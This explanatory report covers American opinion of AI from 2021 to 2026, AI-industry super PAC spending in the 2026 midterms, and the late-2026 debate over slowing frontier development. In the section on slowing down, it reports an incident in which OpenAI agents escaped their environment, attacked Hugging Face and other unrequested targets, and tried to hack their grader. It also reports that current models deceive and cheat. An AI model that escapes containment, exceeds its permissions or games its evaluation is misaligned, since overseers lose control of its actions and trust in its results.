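Some campaign research uses random assignment. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested messages about biased AI on 7,867 American adults. A comparison group saw no message, and the other participants had to keep one on screen for at least 30 seconds. Some messages used analogies, such as one between AI and an amplifier that makes society's biases louder. The institute advises advocates to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public.

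The institute's advice may not suit the public that advocates now face. The three survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, beginning before ChatGPT's release, and the institute published its advice in May 2026. A message about how AI finds patterns in data may have taught people more when few had used a chatbot than it would now.

Groups with an interest in the debate fund academic work too. The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally supports free-market causes, paid for the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, and a fellowship programme on AI safety paid for Field's. It is more useful to distinguish studies that compare randomly assigned groups from studies that don't. It also helps that Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, as did Brodeur and colleagues.

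### Combinations with evidence

| Audience | Message | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | One hopeful or fearful sentence | Support for AI | Small gap between the two, no clear change from no message (Bingaman and colleagues) |
| Public | AI's environmental benefits or costs | Beliefs about the environment | Large shifts both ways (Brodeur and colleagues) |
| Public | AI's environmental benefits or costs | Regulation, subsidies, purchases | Smaller shifts, often in one direction only (Brodeur and colleagues) |
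| Public | Warnings of extinction | Belief that AI could cause it | Small rise, found twice (Hoes and Gilardi) |
| Public | Warnings of extinction | Concern about present harms | No consistent fall (Hoes and Gilardi) |
| Public | Human-like or plain wording | Views of AI | Little or no difference (Hou and colleagues) |
| AI experts | Texts about AI safety | Beliefs about AI risk | No detectable change in a very small sample (Field) |
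| State legislative offices | A story or expert information | Clicks and webinar attendance | About a third more (*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*) |

Messages most clearly changed beliefs about the exact subject of the text, measured immediately among people who had read only one side. The evidence is weaker for policy views and for experts, and none of these experiments tested investors or the heads of AI companies. Castelo and Ward found no reliable advantage from tailoring arguments for medical AI to conservatives.

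None of the experiments measured votes. Political advertisers repeat a message for weeks, usually against opponents, hoping to change how people vote. To test whether this works, researchers would need to randomise advertisements across households or districts and compare turnout and results.

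## How the American public turned against AI, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has tracked public opinion of AI by repeatedly asking Americans whether its increased use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Year | More concerned | More excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
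| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT spread and the pause letter and extinction statement appeared. More people had heard about AI by then, but what they heard probably mattered more. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little, so wider awareness does not explain the change.

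Overall concern has barely changed since 2023 because age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Other surveys show a second rise, in 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share without an opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4, so the change came more from undecided people than from optimists. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026.

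Pew's question may have missed the second rise because people who were already more concerned than excited had no way to report that they had grown more worried.

### Five surveys, five levels

Roser compared five probability surveys from 2026. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, but the comparison shows how much the size of the gap depends on the question. The table gives four of the surveys.

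| Survey | Subject | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good to society | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June and July | Effect on the country over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | None offered | 34% |

The fifth, by Ipsos, asked people to rate AI's effect on society on a scale, and 17% chose "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". The positive share was highest in Quinnipiac's survey, which offered no middle answer. Negative answers still outnumbered positive ones there by about three to two, compared with nearly six to one in Pew's.

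Quinnipiac also asked about concern and excitement separately. In March, 80% were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

### What the autumn 2026 polls measured

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, conducted by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. That question did not cover what anyone should do about the pace, but Quinnipiac's September poll did. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans would rather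 slow development than stop it.

**Threat to survival.** In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report on that September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably be very concerned, so this figure doesn't show how many people expect it to happen. When respondents had to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

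**Regulation.** Two-thirds of Americans (66%) want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support had grown 6 points since December 2025, and 57% of people who love AI also want more regulation. Navigator advises progressive campaigners, but Quinnipiac found even more support (86%) for making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down. Quinnipiac asked about a specific and attractive rule, which probably raised the figure.

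The public's priorities for regulating AI differ from the White House's. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half thought it highly important to compete with China.

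**Trust in companies.** In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Gallup asks about businesses in general, most of which use AI rather than build it. In May, 27% of its respondents trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

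### Growth and cures, but not jobs

Americans partly accept the abundance narrative, and they believe it most about medicine. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers 13 areas that AI might affect. For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. In each of the other 12 areas, more people expected a negative effect than a positive one, and the results were worst for privacy, children's safety online and jobs.

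Americans are less hopeful about AI in treatment than in research. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 43% expected AI to do more good than harm in health care and 45% expected the reverse. Even if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a person, 81% would want both the tool and a person to read them.

Many people also expect AI to bring growth. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI will speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30 points on whether it will create more jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), only 19% expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy. "The economy" covers wages and prices as well as output, which may explain some of the difference.

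In a May survey by YouGov (2026), 64% of respondents thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone. Of this group, 69% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. Among those who thought shared gains likely, 55% were optimistic. So a campaigner who proves that AI will raise output may only confirm what many listeners already believe, without addressing their doubt that they will share in the gains.

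### Why concern rose

Almost everything about AI grew between 2022 and 2026, including its use, news coverage of it, the number of data centres and the wealth of AI companies. Any of these would fit the timing of the public's turn against AI, so a convincing explanation needs evidence beyond timing.

There is good evidence that fear of job losses contributed to the recent rise in concern about AI. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Pew's figures also show that general concern changed most in the age groups where this expectation changed most.

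| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |

The four groups fall in the same order in both columns, but four is a very small number, and each change has a margin of error of several points. Individual answers also fit the pattern. In YouGov's May survey, 74% of people who were very worried about jobs their families depend on were pessimistic about AI, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all. But general dislike of AI could produce both answers, as the affect heuristic predicts, and so could gloom about the economy. Navigator found that 49% of people who were uneasy about their finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29%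 of people who felt confident.

Fear of job loss explains the 2023 jump in concern less well. It was already one of the main reasons for concern in 2021, and Gallup found no increase between 2023 and 2025 in the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Opposition to data centres grew too late to cause the 2023 jump. That year, 69% of voters in Virginia, which has hundreds of data centres, said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community, according to The Spokesman-Review. Later anger about data centres did not spread to AI in general, at least at first. Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in Annenberg's surveys, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance.

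People's views of the AI industry may shape their views of data centres, rather than the other way round. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, reports a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but use their opinion of a data centre to express their opinion of the AI industry. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) adds that opposition was linked to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government, but not to living nearby. The link with distrust is a correlation, because the institute could randomise the type of facility but not people's distrust.

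Annenberg's results suggest that people are judging the companies more than the technology. Heavy users of AI were much less negative about its effect on the country than people who never used it, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60%, compared with 64% of non-users).

**Electricity bills.** In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of people who opposed a local data centre gave electricity costs as a reason, but they were choosing from a list of only three. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which 1,000 Americans said in November 2025 what they expected a data centre to do to their area. People who expected it to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than people who expected it to raise them. Controlling for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality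 of life cut that gap by about half. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, but this measure is vague and could include noise, traffic or simple dislike.

Electricity bills still seem to matter somewhat. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres softens if companies commit to paying the related electricity costs. All of this evidence concerns data centres, and it is still untested whether higher bills make people think worse of AI itself.

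**Children.** The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% in the year to March 2026. Parents do not seem more anxious about AI than other people. In Navigator's survey, 46% of mothers were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 45% of all women, as were 29% of fathers, compared with 34% of all men. Concern about children may be widespread among people who have none at home, but these figures do not suggest that raising a child increases it.

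**Experience of the products.** People who use AI are the least hostile to it, which is evidence against the idea that bad experiences with chatbots turned the public against AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, party and other traits. Disappointed users may have stopped using AI, however, which would hide some bad experiences.

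**News of incidents.** In experiments, reading alarming texts has lowered people's opinion of AI, but the effect of real news is harder to assess. In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after warnings about AI agents escaping control, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. This suggests the warnings had little effect on that opinion. They could have changed views on AI and human survival, but Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure for comparison.

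**Distrust of the companies.** Young adults again stand out. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Among all adults, trust rose when the share who saw more harm than good fell, and fell when that share rose again. This pattern is stronger evidence of a link than a trend in one direction would be, but it cannot show whether distrust of companies made people fear AI or the reverse.

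### Salience and everyday use

AI is still a minor issue for most Americans. When Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7% chose AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The October share was level with crime and taxes, but far below inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

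A different method had given a similar result in March. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced with a climate campaign, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues but found it rising faster than any other. Both methods may understate AI's importance, because a voter who fears losing work to AI could choose "jobs" instead.

AI became a more salient issue while people were using it more. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used it for research rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that most Americans use AI at least once a day, although its favourability had dropped sharply since December.

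The heaviest users are less worried than everyone else, which explains some of this apparent contradiction. People can also use a chatbot without trusting it much, since they can check its answers before relying on them. Only 21% of respondents told Quinnipiac in March that they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time.

People also separate their own situation from the country's. In the same poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Workers who do fear for their jobs gain little by giving up AI, because their employers can adopt it anyway and colleagues who use it may get more done. Regulation applies to everyone, which may be why 62% of frequent users want more of it.

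## Campaign money and the 2026 US elections

People with a financial stake in AI spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. They mainly used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

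### The two networks

The money came mostly from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that would override state AI laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The donation figures in the table come largely from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
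| Launched | August 2025 | Some months later |
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Known donations | $125 million | $41 million |
| Arm that backs Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm that backs Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

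Marc Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says donors give such money to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

Federal law bars companies from giving money to candidates for Congress but lets most of them give unlimited amounts to super PACs. Anthropic instead gave its $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. No law requires this restriction, and compliance is hard to check. Public First Action passed about $24 million to the network's super PACs. Other donors may have supplied all of it, but a gift that pays for a group's other work frees more of its remaining money for campaigns.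 Amodei personally gave $1 million.

Some of Leading the Future's spending is hard to trace too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges this breaks disclosure rules.

### A strategy from the crypto industry

AI donors have given more than $180 million and closely copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, and two allied groups spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 elections (Tech Brew, 2026). Fairshake built a fund too large for politicians to ignore, spent heavily against a few candidates who favoured strict rules, and gave smaller sums to allies and likely winners in both parties.

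This strategy targets politicians more than voters. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that when the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake said it was "thanks to our efforts". Other senators had reason to fear the group even if Brown would have lost anyway. An AI group could likewise frighten Congress out of regulating AI without persuading voters that AI is good.

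The strategy ran into trouble in March 2026, when AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the AI networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as someone who "fought back against MAGA" (Trump's movement), and another that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. By April, AI-linked groups whose names did not indicate a connection to the industry had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven Texas candidates, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

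AI's low salience explains why Leading the Future avoided the subject, and why Public First often did too, better than AI's unpopularity does. Advertisers who want votes talk about whatever voters care about most, which in 2026 was rarely AI. Unpopularity could explain Leading the Future's choice but not Public First's, since most Americans want more regulation. Crypto's super PACs also avoided mentioning crypto in crucial races in 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

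One exception was in Kansas, where a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". Outside the election campaigns, the industry ran sentimental commercials suggesting that data centres would save small towns. Leading the Future's advocacy group, Build American AI, boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimates that it spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar each. The supporters may be sincere, but their number reflects the advertising budget as much as enthusiasm for AI.

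Candidates' own advertisements were less even-handed. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* found techno-optimism in none of the campaigns, but criticism of technology companies was common among Democrats. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements on the subject, which cost an estimated $60 million. It had found only two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024.

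Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so this many campaigns would not have chosen a message that tested badly. This is decent evidence of what strategists believed, although Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and its count is not limited to AI. Most of the advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and fewer warned of AI's dangers. Strategists evidently thought they would win more votes by talking about electricity bills and rich donors than about human extinction, and almost none by talking about abundance.

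### The New York primary

The networks' biggest fight was over the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in New York City. One candidate, state Assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that regulates AI. Sledge counts $21.3 million that the two networks spent for or against him, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

Stan's later breakdown adds up to slightly more, with over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and nearly twice as much, about $15 million, from Public First for him. Bores still lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

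Both sides could find encouragement in the result. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, who lost. One of his supporters, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), said the backlash had lifted Bores to "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. The supporter thought the network didn't celebrate because it knew it had not caused the defeat. Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

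Nobody can know how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race, but Leading the Future gained little on policy because the winner had also made AI safety part of his campaign. Other legislators could see from the race that writing an AI law may draw $8 million of hostile advertising, but may also attract $15 million of support. Crypto's opponents had no comparable funder in 2024, so Fairshake's threats were more frightening.

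### The retreat from contested races

Leading the Future kept $31 million in reserve after the early primaries, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Axios expected the super PAC's influence to grow by November, but the group largely avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

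Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC received no new donations between July and September. But the network still had $34 million in late October and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so lack of money can't explain the retreat. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how far the public had turned against AI. Caution may have been another reason, since a gift to a candidate who is sure to win earns goodwill without making an enemy of the other party.

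The main exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The table lists nine competitive races from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, that had AI money and a result by the next morning. White's figure for South Carolina is a little lower than Stan's. Some of the money went to the same candidates' primaries.

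| Race | AI money | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for the Republican (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for the Republican (Public First) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
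| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for the Republican (Leading the Future), $612,000 against (Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against the Republican (Public First), $977,000 for the Democrat (You Can Push Back, which focuses on AI regulation) | Lost |
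| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for the Republican (Public First) | Won |

Republicans lost eight of the nine races, so a candidate's party predicts the result better than the source of the AI money does. Even the Alabama Republican backed by Public First, which wants tighter rules, lost.

### Why win rates mislead

Groups that back likely winners can report high win rates. In 2026 a Fairshake spokesman said the crypto network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White, whose count differs slightly, separates the races by how close they were.

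| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

The overall rate is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of races:

(74 × 100% + 18 × 56%) / 92 = 91%

Fairshake could have lost all 18 competitive races and still reported a win rate of 80%. Giving small sums to another 100 candidates who were certain to win would have raised its actual rate to 96% without changing the result of any election.

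A win rate also gives small and large contributions equal weight. Fairshake's three losses in competitive general election races accounted for $58.6 million of crypto's $170 million, about a third, but only three of the 92 races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates.

The same gap appears when AI and crypto money are combined. White's *Election results* examines earlier primary spending in 88 of the seats on the November ballot. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 (91%), but 28% of their money went to the losing side. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so a high win rate there would be weak evidence of its influence.

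Critics can also mislead with totals. AI and crypto groups together lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called in November. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but more than four-fifths of that was crypto money in the Ohio Senate election.

### The national swing to the Democrats

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In October, before the vote, Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His company's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

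The Democrats won nearly everywhere. They took at least seven Senate seats from the Republicans (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). They had held 214 seats in the House of Representatives, and the next morning's projections ranged from 255 in *Your Comprehensive Guide to Yesterday’s Election Results* (Redman, 2026) to 261 in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026).

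A swing that large could have defeated most of the Republicans with AI money, whatever voters thought of AI. Kansas and South Carolina were both major upsets, although AI groups spent only $81,000 in one and more than $4 million in the other. In Ohio, crypto groups opposed Sherrod Brown in 2024 and he lost. They opposed him again in 2026 with $64 million, more than the industry had ever spent on one race, and he won. The national mood is a more likely reason for the difference than a change in Ohioans' views on cryptocurrency. Rich people with other interests also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, notes that Elon Musk's choice in Texas lost, as did two billionaires who ran for office themselves.

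Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped shape key races. Hashim argues that AI does not seem to have decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits the polls better, because far more voters gave priority to the cost of living than to AI. Anger about data centres could still have added to anger about prices, especially where Democratic advertisements connected the two. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare candidates who used such advertisements with similar candidates who did not, and account for campaigns choosing to run them where they were likely to work.

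The ballot measures are better evidence of opinion, because voters could decide on data centres without choosing between parties. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Opponents probably pushed for votes mainly where they expected to win, so the result may exaggerate national hostility. Some of these voters may like AI but not want a large, noisy building nearby. Even so, the measures were a much clearer defeat for the industry than anything in the congressional results.

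## AI leaders and governments divide over slowing down, 2026

While AI groups were spending on the midterm elections, the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for limits on their own work. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected a six-month pause in 2023, but by September 2026 several company leaders wanted to slow down. The White House, which had adopted the abundance narrative in 2025, told them there was no need.

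### From a staff letter to the chief executives

On 28 July, employees of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI systems) published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,134 signatories at launch included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to start one, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

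Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why the companies wanted help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. An AI company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and one that races while its rivals slow down gains customers from them. So they all race, even if they would all prefer a slower pace that applied to everyone.

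That summer, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought no company had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

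On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own progress by helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which, by Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

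His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, responded "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed by early afternoon. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

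Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn about alignment by studying them. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

### The November proposals

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. "Many" is vague, but Amodei confirmed part of the story, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model.

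Six days later, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggests letting the government block training or releases. He opposes a full pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits.

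The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The proposal seems to conflict with Brockman's large donations to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation, though the two could be consistent if he wants one strict national law instead of many state laws.

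Anthropic's own waiting period will be 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep up in the race. If a company takes 120 days to get from one model to the next and stops all work during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

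Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said the extra time had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. He also said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs, so a $10 million audit would be negligible for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would ruin one with $10 million. He adds that such rules are entirely unsuited to the many businesses that build small custom models.

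A law could address Sacks's concern by exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 does. But safety advocates reply that small models are dangerous too, because anyone can download some of them and remove the safeguards. Lawmakers can't fully satisfy both sides, since an exemption that protects start-ups leaves this danger in place, and a law without one would cause much of the harm Sacks fears.

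Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring officials to approve its models. It works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

The abundance narrative's central argument is that delaying AI delays its benefits, and Amodei accepts much of it. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Whether a slowdown is justified depends largely on how bad the feared catastrophe would be, so people who agree about the cures can still disagree completely about slowing down. Suppose faster AI would save 10 million lives a year, and a one-year slowdown would therefore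 lose 10 million. If the worst plausible catastrophe would also kill 10 million people, the slowdown would have to cut its probability from 100% to zero to break even. If it would kill all 8 billion people, cutting its probability by an eighth of a percentage point would be enough.

The example favors the opponents by assuming that a few months' delay in AI would delay treatments by just as long. New drugs need clinical trials, so the delay to treatments may be shorter.

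Berkowitz writes that nobody in China was changing their mind in the same way, and opponents argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and he wants to protect that lead by keeping export controls on advanced technology. If the lead were six months and each day of waiting shortened it by a day, a 90-day wait for each model would use it up after two models. His case therefore depends on an eventual agreement with China. So far the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

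### A survey of national security practitioners

Policymakers' private views are hard to measure, but *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, gives some evidence. The institute surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired generals. They responded between 30 April and 15 July, before the Hugging Face incident (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

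| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse by adversaries is one of the top three AI threats | 72% |
| The chance of an AI catastrophe is at or above the level they would accept to keep the US in the lead | 61% |
| There is at least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050 | 40% |
| AI will operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within ten years | 33% |

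The second and third rows are consistent only if some respondents tolerate very little risk. If everyone answered both questions, at least 21% put the chance below 5% and still considered it at or above their limit.

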